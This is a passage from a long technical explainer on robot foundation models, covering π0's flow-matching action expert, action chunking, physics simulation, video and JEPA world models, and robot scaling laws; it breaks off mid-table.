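Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe a design in *π0* that several later VLAs follow. They started from PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion weights already trained on images and text from the web, and added a smaller network of 300 million weights called the action expert. They then trained the two together on more than 10,000 hours of robot data.

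For each decision, π0 receives two or three camera images, a typed instruction and the robot's joint angles. An image encoder turns each patch of each image into a list of numbers called a token. The instruction becomes tokens in the same format, so the large network can process the word "mug" together with the patches that show a mug. In each of the network's 18 layers, a calculation called attention estimates how relevant the tokens are to one another and mixes information from the relevant ones. After several layers, the token for a patch showing the mug's handle can also encode that the patch belongs to the object named in the instruction.

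The action expert has its own tokens, one for the joint angles and 50 for the next 50 movements. It receives information about the images and the instruction from the large network only through attention, and sends none back. The large network's results therefore stay the same however often the action expert revises the movements, so π0 computes them once and stores them.

On an RTX 4090 with three cameras, the image encoders take 14 milliseconds, the rest of the large network takes 32, and ten rounds of the action expert take 27, for a total of 73. Black and colleagues made the action expert small because it has to run repeatedly.

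### Flow matching

If some demonstrators move the arm to the left of a bottle and others to the right, an action expert trained only to minimize average error would average the two paths and steer the arm into the bottle. Flow matching avoids this by training the network to turn random numbers into movements gradually.

During training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk *A* and a chunk of random noise ε of the same size. It picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

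*x* = (1 − τ)ε + τ*A*

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network *v* receives the blend, τ and the observation *o*, and has to output the direction from the noise to the demonstration, *A* − ε. Training minimises the average of

‖*v*(*x*, τ, *o*) − (*A* − ε)‖²

over many demonstrations, samples of noise and values of τ. To produce a chunk at run time, the computer starts from fresh noise at τ = 0 and repeatedly applies

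new *x* = *x* + δ × *v*(*x*, τ, *o*)

while raising τ by δ each time. π0 takes ten steps with δ = 0.1.

Training still minimises a squared error, but taking several short steps keeps the result from ending up in the middle again. Suppose the chunk is a single number, −1 for left and +1 for right. Pure noise contains no information about which way the demonstrator went, so the best output points towards 0, and one full-length step would finish there. After a few short steps, however, the position does contain some information. Say *x* is 0.4 at τ = 0.5. The noise must have been −0.2 if the demonstration went right, or 1.8 if it went left, and 1.8 is about five times less likely under a normal distribution. The best output now points right, and the remaining steps move *x* towards +1. Noise that starts below zero leads to −1 in the same way. The arm therefore sometimes goes left and sometimes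 right, but almost never straight ahead.

Each step takes time, so designers want as few as possible. Yu and colleagues use four, and *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses five for Physical Intelligence's later model. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that cutting the steps from ten to two reduced the wait for a chunk from 262 milliseconds to 154 on an older graphics card. It gives success rates only for the ten-step version, so the effect on skill is unknown. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a single-step version that starts from the robot's last ten movements instead of from noise. This may work because recent movements are a better guide to the next ones than random numbers are.

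The main alternative to flow matching is to output movements the way a language model outputs words. A common method divides the range of each joint into 256 steps and treats each step as a word. Two arms with seven values each would need 14 × 50 = 700 words for a chunk of 50 movements, and the large network would have to run once per word. *Mind to Hand* (2025), by the robot maker Astribot, describes a model called Lumo-1 that combines the two approaches. It first learns a compact vocabulary of movements, because that makes training more stable, and then gains a flow-matching action expert for speed.

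Flow matching may improve success rates as well as speed. *GeoSem-WAM* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists published LIBERO results in which π0 averages 94.2 per cent with flow matching and 85.5 per cent with compressed movement words. Most of the difference comes from the long tasks, where the figures are 85.2 and 60.2 per cent. Because the results don't come from a single experiment, differences in training may account for part of the gap.

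### Fifty movements from one pass

π0 takes 73 milliseconds per pass, so if each pass produced one movement, the robot could make fewer than 14 movements a second. Most of Physical Intelligence's arms run at 50. π0 instead produces a chunk of 50 movements per pass, enough for one second. Black and colleagues have the robot carry out the first 25 before computing a new chunk, so the network has to run only about twice a second. Even if the arm waits during each computation, it makes 25 movements every 0.573 seconds, or about 44 a second. If the computation overlapped with the motion, a network almost seven times slower could still supply 50 movements a second.

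Carrying out all 25 movements before computing a new chunk makes the robot respond late to changes. If somebody slides the mug away at half a metre per second just after the camera captures it, the mug will have travelled more than 25 centimetres by the last movement, while the arm is still reaching for the mug's old position. Computing a new chunk after every five movements would reduce the error, but the network would have to run five times as often. Black and colleagues also tried averaging overlapping chunks, which made the policy worse, perhaps because averaging a path to the left of the bottle with one to the right produces a path into the bottle.

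π0.7 uses real-time chunking to remove the pauses. While the arm carries out one chunk, the computer works out the next from a newer image. The arm will have made several more movements by the time the answer arrives, so the network receives those movements as an input and continues from where they end. Ai and colleagues trained it with simulated delays of up to 12 movements, or 240 milliseconds at 50 movements a second. On an H100, a data-centre chip, π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds in its simplest form and at most 127 with all its optional inputs, which is well within that range. The version of the method they use adds no computing time of its own. But it only hides the delay. A chunk that arrives after 240 milliseconds still aims at where the mug was 12 centimetres earlier.

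The delay may matter very little when objects stay still. Yu and colleagues had a two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it into a power strip. Their largest policy was the slowest to compute, at 384 milliseconds per chunk, but its successful attempts took a median of 114 seconds. The 2-billion-weight version needed 311 milliseconds per chunk, but its successful attempts took a median of 147 seconds, mostly because it spent longer getting the plug into the socket.

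### Networks that run at different speeds

π0 runs both networks again for every chunk. Other designs let a small network respond quickly while a large one updates its interpretation of the scene more slowly. Figure, a humanoid robot maker, built its Helix model this way, and NVIDIA's *R²D²* describes GR00T N1 as a "dual-system architecture" inspired by human cognition.

*ScaleVLA* suggests how much time such a separation could save, since its small network copies the design of a later GR00T model. That network takes 72 of the policy's 216 milliseconds. If it could reuse stored results from the large network, it could respond almost 14 times a second instead of fewer than 5. But its information about the scene would then be older than its information about the arm. If someone moved the mug behind a kettle, the arm might keep reaching for the wrong place until the large network ran again.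 NVIDIA attributes the higher success rates of GR00T N1.5 to better architecture and better data together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

π0.7 works at several speeds. The robot makes up to 50 movements a second, and the main network produces a new chunk after every 15 or 25 of them. A separate image generator with 14 billion weights can supply a picture of what the scene should look like when the current step is finished, such as an open fridge. It makes a new picture when the step changes or after four seconds. Each picture takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, and the arm keeps moving in the meantime.

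Generalist AI has a related method called Harmonic Reasoning, in which a model learns to think and act at the same time. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes the method in one sentence and gives no measurement of its effect. It does report that models with 1 billion weights stopped improving early in pretraining, while models with 6 and 7 billion learned more from the data. The company based this comparison on errors in predicted movements, not on completed tasks.

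### Rounding the weights and skipping work

Storing each weight in fewer bits makes it faster to read but rounds it more coarsely. If the weights lie between −0.8 and 0.8, eight bits give values about 0.006 apart and four bits give values about 0.1 apart, so four-bit rounding turns 0.37 into 0.4.

π0.7 has about 4 billion weights in its large network and 860 million in its action expert, which runs five times per chunk. The processor therefore has to read roughly 8.3 billion weights each time. At the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's Thor, the reading alone would take about 61 milliseconds with two bytes per weight, 30 with one byte and 15 with half a byte. Whether the robot can still insert a plug after this rounding is a separate question that only trials can answer. Ai and colleagues use eight-bit arithmetic for their image generator, in combination with several other changes, so the 1.25 seconds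 doesn't show how much the rounding saved.

Better software can speed up a network with almost no loss of accuracy. *From Pixels to Actions* describes compiling the network into faster code and reusing some results within each request. This cut the time for one pass from 515 milliseconds to 283 and moved the predicted positions by at most 0.002 centimetres. Other methods drop image tokens or reuse old calculations, which changes the output more. Three such methods score between 74.4 and 74.9 per cent in the LIBERO results that Ma and colleagues list, slightly below the 76.5 per cent of OpenVLA, an early VLA that outputs movements as words.

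### Learning to predict video and movement together

Some newer policies start from a video generator instead of a model for images and text. Their developers train them to predict both the robot's next movements and what the cameras will record, on the theory that predicting video requires learning how objects move. But generating video while the robot works would be slow.

Ma and colleagues train their model to predict video but skip the prediction at run time. The model, built on a video generator with 5 billion weights, processes the current image once and then produces movements by flow matching. It averages 98.55 per cent on LIBERO, practically the same as LingBot-VA (98.50), which generates future video as it acts. The benefit of predicting video therefore seems to come mostly from what the network learns in training, as Ma and colleagues also conclude from earlier work.

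Also training the network to predict depth and the type of object at each point in the image raised the LIBERO average from 97.60 to 98.55 per cent, or 19 more successes in 2,000 attempts. The improvement is small, but it required no change to the design of the network that runs on the robot. The parts that make the extra predictions are removed before the robot uses the policy, so only the network's weights differ.

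Starting from a video model may matter more. Ma and colleagues built on a model that scored 91.8 per cent on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, without any earlier training on robots. π0.5, which had that training, scored 79.8 per cent. The two models differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to video training alone.

### Whether architecture supplies skill

Action chunks, rounding and faster code don't give a robot new skills. At best, they let it make the movements the original network would have produced, but sooner or on a cheaper chip.

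Physical Intelligence similarly considers the training recipe, not the architecture, decisive for π0.7, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Ai and colleagues write, less strongly, that they "do not aim to propose a new architecture or model design" so much as a way to learn from more varied data. In its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the company also attributes the model's ability to generalise to its broad data and detailed prompts.

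The recipe consists largely of labelling the training data in more detail. Earlier models in the series learned from short descriptions such as "fold the towel". The training examples for π0.7 can also include how long the attempt took, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the robot made a mistake, and a picture of the intended result. This lets the company train on clumsy and failed attempts without the robot learning to repeat them. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a duration shorter than about 85 per cent of the recorded attempts.

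Ai and colleagues tested the labels on recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts with a robot. They trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings and on all of them, each time with and without the labels. With labels, the models kept improving as recordings were added, even though the average quality fell, whereas without labels, adding recordings could make the robot perform worse. In another comparison, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data substantially reduced success on unfamiliar tasks, while removing a random fifth did much less harm.

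These company results are good evidence that the recipe matters. They can't show that it matters more than architecture, because the experiments never change the network. π0.7 also has parts that π0 lacked, including an encoder for up to six earlier images from each camera, taken one second apart. If a coffee machine looks the same before and after the robot presses a button, a policy that receives only the current image can't distinguish the two situations, however many demonstrations it learns from. Similarly, a network that can output only an average can't steer an arm round the bottle, however much data it is trained on. Architecture therefore limits what a policy can learn, but the policy still needs data to learn from.

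*ScaleVLA* is closer to a controlled test of the network itself. Yu and colleagues left the weights of each large network unchanged and trained only the small network that produces movements. They kept the small network's design, starting weights, demonstrations and amount of training the same. The table gives success rates for three sizes of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 and for DeepSeek's model. The last column is for LIBERO tasks whose objects or surroundings were changed after training.

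| Weights in the large network | 5 demonstrations per task | 50 demonstrations per task | Changed objects or surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 39.4% | 85.6% | 23.3% |
| 8 billion | 60.6% | 88.6% | 31.3% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 95.2% | 30.1% |
| 552 billion | 77.4% | 95.4% | 45.1% |

The largest network succeeds nearly twice as often as the smallest when given five demonstrations, but with 50 it does no better than a network a seventeenth of its size. Here a larger network mostly makes up for having few demonstrations. More data doesn't always close the gap, though. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, the largest network's lead over the best smaller one grew from about 5 points to 9 when the demonstrations per task increased from 30 to 100.

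Size may not be the cause, because DeepSeek's model also differs in training and internal design and receives more than twice as many tokens for each observation. Another model with 32 billion weights, Qwen3-VL, scored only 22.8 per cent on the changed tasks, below both of the 2-billion-weight models in the study. What the networks had learned beforehand probably matters at least as much as their size. All the researchers list Galbot, a robot company, among their affiliations.

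Although DeepSeek's model wasn't trained as a robot policy, the computation spent on its general training reduced the number of demonstrations a robot needed. This is encouraging for people who expect computing power to be enough. However, the robot still needed demonstrations, and the best policy failed more than half the time when the objects or surroundings changed.

The charger trials compared this general knowledge with robot experience. From familiar starting positions, the policy with the 552-billion-weight network succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, and the 2-billion-weight version in 4 of 10. If the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur about 6 times in 100. Yu and colleagues also attached their small network to the large network of π0.5, which is much smaller than the 552-billion-weight one but had already learned from a great deal of robot data. That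 policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts from familiar positions and 7 of 15 from unfamiliar ones, where the policy with the 552-billion-weight network succeeded in 8 of 15. These attempts are too few to tell the two policies apart, so robot data may have helped π0.5's network as much as general training helped the 552-billion-weight one. The team did not test a network of 552 billion weights that had also learned from robot data.

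## Modelling physics in real time

The second premise of the claim is that software can model the relevant physics at least as fast as it happens. Before deployment, a robot's policy can practise in a simulator for as long as its developers can pay for, so a slow simulator only makes training longer. While moving, a robot can also use a model to predict the results of several possible actions and choose the best. Only this prediction strictly needs real-time physics, because it must arrive before the event. A robot that predicts as it moves can also look again and correct its errors, whereas errors in a training simulator end up in the policy's weights.

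### How a physics engine advances a scene

A physics engine is a program that uses the laws of mechanics to calculate how objects move. Two common ones in robotics are MuJoCo, which Google DeepMind maintains, and PhysX, the engine inside NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Each stores the state of the scene, meaning the positions and velocities of every body and joint, and moves it forward by a short time step *h*, over and over:

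1. Find the bodies that touch or overlap.
2. Add up the forces that don't come from contact, such as gravity and the pull of the motors.
3. Calculate the contact forces.
4. Update the velocities, then the positions.

For a single block of mass *m* under a total force *F*, the update is

new *v* = *v* + *h* × *F* ÷ *m*
new *x* = *x* + *h* × new *v*

A robot arm needs a matrix in place of *m*, because turning one joint also moves everything beyond it.

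Contact forces are the hard part, because no formula gives them directly. The engine has to search for forces that satisfy several conditions at once. If *d* is the gap between two surfaces, *N* the force pressing them apart and *T* the friction along them, the conditions are

*d* ≥ 0, *N* ≥ 0, *N* × *d* = 0, *T* ≤ μ*N*

Bodies don't pass through each other, surfaces push only where they touch and never pull, and friction can't exceed the pressing force times μ, the coefficient of friction, which depends on both surfaces. A hand round a mug might have ten contact points. Each can stick, slide or separate, which makes 59,049 combinations, far too many to try at every step. The simulator PhysX instead corrects the contacts one after another in repeated rounds. Another simulator, MuJoCo, lets bodies overlap very slightly, which turns the search into a problem with a single answer that a computer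 can find quickly. Both methods give up some accuracy for speed.

### The block and its unknown friction

Suppose a robot pushes a one-kilogram block along a table and lets go when the block is moving at 0.5 metres per second. Friction stops it after a distance of

*v*² ÷ (2μ*g*)

where *g* is 9.81 m/s². If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, the block slides 4.2 centimetres. If it is 0.2, the block slides 6.4.

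A physics engine that takes 180 steps a second predicts the sliding block's motion fairly well. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, friction slows the block by 0.016 m/s at each step, and the block stops on the 31st step after 4.1 centimetres. This is 1.4 millimetres less than the exact distance, only because the steps are coarse. A processor ten times as fast could take ten times as many steps in the same time, reducing the error to about 0.14 millimetres. But if the true coefficient were 0.2, the prediction would still be wrong by about 2 centimetres.

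The friction coefficient can be found by pushing the block or watching it slide, but not by using a faster processor. Keeping the block sliding takes 2.9 newtons if the coefficient is 0.3, and 2.0 newtons if it is 0.2. A tenth of a second after release, the block on the slippery table is 5 millimetres ahead of where it would be on the rougher one, which a nearby camera can detect.

A supporter of the claim has two decent replies. First, a network that has seen many tables could guess the friction coefficient from how the surface looks, although a thin film of oil may not be visible. Second, the robot often doesn't need the coefficient, because it can keep its finger behind the block and stop pushing when the block arrives. This method works for many ordinary tasks, but the robot must be able to sense what the block is doing, and the method fails when the robot has to let go.

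### Impacts, cloth and liquids

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared physics engines with reality in *GAUGE*. To avoid guessing the objects' properties, they measured friction, stiffness and other properties of real objects and gave the values to three engines, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. (Newton uses MuJoCo's method for rigid objects.) They recorded the real objects' motion with 16 infrared cameras and repeated each real experiment 20 times. In the table, a score of 1 means that the simulation differs from the average real motion by as much as a typical real repeat does, and higher scores are worse.

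| Motion | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20.0 |
| Rubber ball bouncing | 15.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Satin, stretched | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Satin, sagging | 7.9 | 11.7 | 19.9 |
| Satin, flung | 128.3 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Soft foam, sheared | 26.1 | 15.3 | 26.6 |

Two of the three engines simulate sliding well, so the block is manageable once somebody has measured its friction. The engines simulate impacts much less accurately. At 180 steps a second, a ball falling at 3 m/s moves 1.7 centimetres per step, and its whole contact with the floor may last about one step. In a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls, the simulated balls in Isaac Sim and Newton passed on only 20 and 26 per cent as much momentum as the real ones. Shorter steps might reduce some of these errors, and a specialist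 could probably get better results from each engine, because Wang and colleagues used the default settings.

Cloth is also hard to model because it can take so many shapes. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500, and any part of the towel can touch any other part. The engines' predictions for flung satin differed enormously, even with the same measured stiffness, because each engine uses a different approximation of how cloth behaves. For foam, the team had to raise the rate to 900 steps a second to keep the calculation stable, and the smallest errors were still at least ten times the real variation.

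Many cloth simulators avoid the contact problem. According to *FabricBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots that handle fabric, SoftGym attaches nearby points of the cloth to the gripper by rule, and GarmentLab does so for points within a set distance when the gripper closes. A policy trained in these simulators doesn't have to learn how to pinch the cloth, because closing the gripper in roughly the right place is enough. *FabricBench* instead uses only contact forces to calculate whether the cloth stays in the gripper.

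*GAUGE* leaves out liquids, a problem that more computing power directly helps with. Dividing a 250-millilitre glass of water into one-millimetre cubes gives 250,000 cubes. Halving their width gives eight times as many, and the time step usually has to halve too, so the calculation takes about sixteen times as long.

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful, because it can rank policies correctly even if, for example, every simulated block slides slightly too far. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work, SIMPLER, in which carefully matched simulations reliably predicted which of several policies would do better on a real robot.

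### Predicting while the robot moves

Model-predictive control is the standard way to use a model during a movement. The computer repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the present state *s* from the sensors.
2. Generate many candidate sequences of actions for the next second or so.
3. Run the model forward for each candidate.
4. Score each predicted outcome, for instance by how far the block ends up from its target.
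5. Generate new candidates close to the best ones, and repeat from step 3 a few times.
6. Carry out only the first action or two of the best sequence, then start again with fresh sensor readings.

The computer looks for the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₕ that minimise the total cost of the states the model *f* predicts, where each state is *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Processor speed matters a great deal. Simulating a thousand candidates for one second each, at 180 steps per simulated second, takes 180,000 steps. Making ten new plans a second, without any refinement, takes 1.8 million steps per second. A faster chip allows the robot to look further ahead, compare more candidates or use finer steps. But all the candidates share the model's errors. If the coefficient of friction is wrong, the computer will choose the wrong push, and replanning can correct the mistake only while the robot can still reach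 the block.

### Practice on thousands of simulated robots

A trained policy avoids this search because the computation is done in advance, during training. Reinforcement learning needs a vast number of attempts, which a graphics processor can supply by simulating thousands of copies of a robot in parallel. Even at real-time speed, 4,096 simulated robots would accumulate 1,024 hours of practice, or about six weeks, in 15 minutes.

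Practice in a single simulated world would teach the policy to rely on that world's friction and weights, which are never quite right. Developers therefore give each copy different values, a method known as domain randomisation. If ξ stands for one set of physical values and *R*(π, ξ) for the total reward that policy π earns with them, training maximises

the average of *R*(π, ξ) over many random choices of ξ

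and not the reward for one supposedly correct ξ. For example, *PRIOR* (2026), which trained a humanoid to walk using a depth camera, varied the coefficient of friction from 0.2 to 1.5, the weight the robot carried by up to 5 kilograms either way, and the mass of each body part by 20 per cent. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also delayed the robot's actions, gradually raising the minimum delay from two time steps to five. Its policies then ran on a real humanoid without further training.

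This kind of training has become very fast. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Each simulated robot got a new target speed and direction every ten seconds. A fifth of the time the target was zero, so it also learned to stand. The floors were a mixture of flat and rough, and the robot was shoved every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. The team randomised friction, body mass, motor response and delay. Within 15 minutes both robots followed the commands in simulation. PPO, the usual learning algorithm, took longer and performed poorly with the frequent shoves, partly because it discards old attempts that the team's algorithms reuse.

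Seo and colleagues also used four larger graphics cards and 16,384 simulated robots to train the G1 to copy human movements, including a dance of more than two minutes that the real robot completed. They show the real robots in videos but don't report a success rate over repeated trials.

Fast training also helps close the sim-to-real gap. Engineers usually try a policy on the real robot, find something the simulator got wrong, correct it and train again. When training takes 15 minutes, they can repeat this many times a day, but they still need the real robot to find the errors.

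### Why running came before handling objects

Errors in estimating friction matter less for walking than for pushing a block. If a foot's sideways force never exceeds 15 per cent of its downward force, the foot will grip any floor with a friction coefficient above 0.15, so the same gait works at 0.2 and at 1.5. Over that range, a block released at 0.5 m/s could slide anywhere from less than 1 centimetre to 6.4 centimetres. Randomising friction during training can therefore produce one gait that suits nearly every floor, but not one blind push that suits every table.

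The robot's makers also know its body in detail, since they chose the motors and weighed the parts. They know much less about the objects in a stranger's kitchen. Brian Machado, chief executive of the robot maker Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to being picked up.

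Handling some objects tolerates error as well as walking does. To lift a 300-gram mug between two fingers, each finger has to squeeze with 4.9 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.3 and 7.4 newtons if it is 0.2, so a robot that always squeezes with 10 newtons will hold the mug in either case, though it could crush a paper cup.

Simulated training can include objects, but it takes much longer. In *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026), training a humanoid to pick up and carry things took about 140 hours on the same type of graphics card, 560 times as long as Seo and colleagues' walking policies. The ratio is only a rough guide because the robots and algorithms differ. If anything, it understates the extra time needed for handling, because this humanoid had flat rubber pads and no fingers. For finer work, developers tend to use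 simulation alongside real demonstrations. NVIDIA reports that adding simulated examples improved success by an average of 38 per cent even when a policy already had 400 real demonstrations, and that varied scenes mattered more than photorealistic ones.

The sprint at Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 shows how far robot locomotion has come. ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. The best robot a year earlier had taken more than 20 seconds. The final a day later was won in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). These times don't show how much of the gain came from simulated practice and how much from stronger motors and legs. Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at the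 University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second run a significant milestone because balance, impacts and mechanical strength all become harder to manage at speed. But the robot hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. Hong said the fall raised more difficult questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and carry on after a mistake.

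### World models that generate video

A learned world model replaces the engineer's equations with a network that predicts what will happen next. This is attractive because nobody has to write down how a material such as satin behaves, provided there are enough recordings of it. Many of these networks generate video because video is plentiful.

NVIDIA's Cosmos models are of this kind, and the company's DreamGen method uses them to generate training data for robots. Developers first adapt a Cosmos model to a particular robot with a small set of real demonstrations. They then prompt it with pictures and instructions to generate videos of that robot doing new tasks in new places. Another network estimates which movements would have produced each video, and a policy learns from both. NVIDIA says this let it develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, instead of the nearly three months it would have taken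 to collect the data by hand. It also reports that video models that scored higher for realistic physics and following instructions led to better policies on real robots. People and other AI models supplied those scores, so the scores measure whether a video looks right.

Haoru Xue's undated blog post *Pathways to Data Scaling Law of Robotics Foundation Model* also points out that generated video lacks joint angles and contact readings. DreamGen's estimation step can recover the path of a hand, but it may not recover grip force, because two videos of a hand holding a mug may look identical even if one grip is twice as tight.

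Wang and colleagues tested whether generated motion is physically correct as well as plausible. They gave six models an opening picture and a description, then tracked the objects in the resulting videos. One of the six was Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move around in. A dropped ball should accelerate at 9.81 m/s². The closest result was from Seedance 2.0, whose ball accelerated at 1.84 m/s², a rate at which a fall of one metre takes 1.04 seconds instead of 0.45. Genie 3's ball hardly accelerated at all, and its acceleration of −0.05 m/s² was in the wrong direction. A real pendulum took 1.06 seconds to swing back and forth. Genie 3's pendulum took 1.90 seconds, although its motion fitted the expected curve almost perfectly.

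Slow motion might explain part of this. If Genie 3 had only slowed time enough to give the pendulum its 1.90 seconds, its ball would still fall at about 3 m/s². The ball behaved differently, so no single value of gravity, even an incorrect one, fits both videos.

The models also made cubes slide down a slope too slowly. For a metal cube, the closest result was an acceleration of 0.43 m/s², compared with a real value of 2.67 m/s². The models had only a picture and some text, while the physics engines were given the measured friction. This difference could partly explain the sliding errors, but not the errors in gravity.

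### LeCun's case for predicting features

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that a network should predict an abstract description of the next moment rather than every pixel. Much of what a camera records is both unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact ripple of a curtain in a draught. A network that must predict every pixel either wastes capacity on such details or averages over the possibilities and produces a blur, whereas an abstract description can omit them. LeCun's design, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has an encoder that turns images into lists of numbers called features, and a predictor that estimates the features of a missing or future part of the scene.

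Meta's V-JEPA 2 applied this to more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then trained a predictor on a small amount of robot data to account for the robot's actions (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026, *RoboJEPA*). A robot arm could use the resulting model to plan how to reach a goal shown in a picture, without training for that particular task.

Generating video has some practical advantages over predicting features. People can watch a video and spot errors such as a floating ball, and any policy can learn from it. Features can't be used directly for either purpose, and Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate network of about 800 million weights to turn their model's predictions into pictures. An encoder might also discard a detail that turns out to matter, such as a two-millimetre gap between a finger and a handle. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that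 learning to generate video may itself produce good features.

Neither approach solves the friction problem. LeCun's argument works for the ripples in the curtain because the robot can ignore them. But the robot needs to know where the block will stop, which is just as unpredictable from a single photograph.

### RoboJEPA

RoboJEPA, which Meta researchers and their collaborators released in October 2026, is the largest test so far of LeCun's approach on robots. The team used a newer encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, without retraining it, and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights. The training data came from 23 public datasets and included 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 types of robot.

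The robot plans by model-predictive control. A person supplies one picture of the finished task. The computer then generates 4,096 sequences of five actions, predicts the features each would lead to, and measures how far these are from the features of the picture. It keeps the best 20 sequences, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this ten times or more before the arm carries out two actions.

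This takes several seconds per plan on a cluster of data-centre chips, which is too slow for real-time control. Based on the paper's timings for the model with 1 billion weights, a single H200 chip would need roughly 20 minutes per plan. By comparison, π0 chooses its next 50 movements in 73 milliseconds on one RTX 4090. Computing power is a constraint here, and more chips would help almost immediately because they can evaluate candidates in parallel.

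The real-world tests used one arm with a simple gripper, which the planner could move and close but not rotate. The table gives success rates for some of the model sizes and for π0.5, which received written instructions instead of a picture.

| Model | Grasp an object | Lift it and keep hold | Pick it up and place it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million weights | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
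| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Larger models clearly grasp and lift better. Zholus and colleagues observed that models with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The trend for placing is weak, and a difference between 17 and 27 per cent could easily be due to chance. The paper says that each model made 30 attempts per task, which can't yield the reported rate of 2 per cent, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The comparison with π0.5 is also imprecise. The team suspects that π0.5 failed at lifting because its training data rarely contained the word "lift", which would be a gap in language rather than physics.

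The most informative result for the claim about computing power is how prediction error fell as training compute *C* grew. The team fitted the curve

error = *E* + *A* × *C*^(α − γ ln *C*)

where *A*, α and γ are constants and *E* is a floor that more computing can't lower. They fitted it to models with up to 2 billion weights and used it to forecast the error of the models with 4 and 8 billion. On recordings from a real arm the forecast was off by 0.0006, against 0.002 for an ordinary power law, which has a constant exponent.

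Models gained new abilities as training compute increased. In simulated kitchens, they could steer the arm through empty space after about 10²⁰ FLOP of training and began to steer it around an obstacle at about 10²¹. None could push an object towards a target before about 10²², even though any movement in the right direction counted as success.

But the curve is flattening. The error floor for the real arm is 0.218, and the fitted values put the error after the largest training run, at 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, only 2 or 3 per cent above it. The floor can be lowered, and the team did so by training the models on longer chains of their own predictions and on sharper images. The fixed encoder may also limit the models. Still, the most ambitious reading of the claim would be tested by increasing computation while keeping robot data fixed, and this experiment, which is close to that test, found little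 improvement left. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more, and more varied, recordings of robots handling things, not just larger models.

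## Training data and scaling laws for robots

The number of additional recordings robots need depends on how quickly their skill improves with data. If the improvement follows a known curve, a company can estimate what a capable robot will cost before building it, and can solve the shortage of recordings by spending enough. More money may not help if the curve flattens early or proves unreliable.

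### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law predicts a model's error from the size of the network, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. Researchers fit it to results they already have and then extend the curve. For data, the usual form is

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c ÷ *D*)^α

where *L* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, *D*c is the amount at which the formula gives an error of 1, and α is an exponent that sets how fast the error falls. Multiplying the data by *k* multiplies the error by *k*^(−α), so halving the error takes

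*k* = 2^(1/α)

times as much data. If α is 0.1, that is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 times as much. If α is 0.3, it is about ten times.

Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of recordings and collects another 10,000 every week. With an exponent of 0.3, it could halve its error in nine weeks, but with an exponent of 0.1, it would need nearly 20 years. Each further halving would multiply the total hours needed by the same factor.

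The formula sets no minimum error, so it implies that enough data can remove any error. Many researchers, including the RoboJEPA team, add a constant for the error that more data can't remove. The formula also treats every hour of data as equally informative. Robot recordings often resemble one another, and *Physical AI* points out that much of a robot dataset therefore behaves like repeated data. In language modelling, training on the same text more than about four times brings rapidly diminishing returns. A robot maker with plenty of chips but few recordings probably can't make much progress by training on the same recordings repeatedly.

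### Exponents from 327 papers

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments in which researchers varied the data, network size or computation and reported success rates. They found 214 experiments with at least three measurements and fitted a separate curve to each, with a floor on the error. The last column of the table gives the increase in data, network size or computation that would halve the error above that floor.

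| What increased | Median exponent | Experiments | Increase that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.217 | 131 | 24 times |
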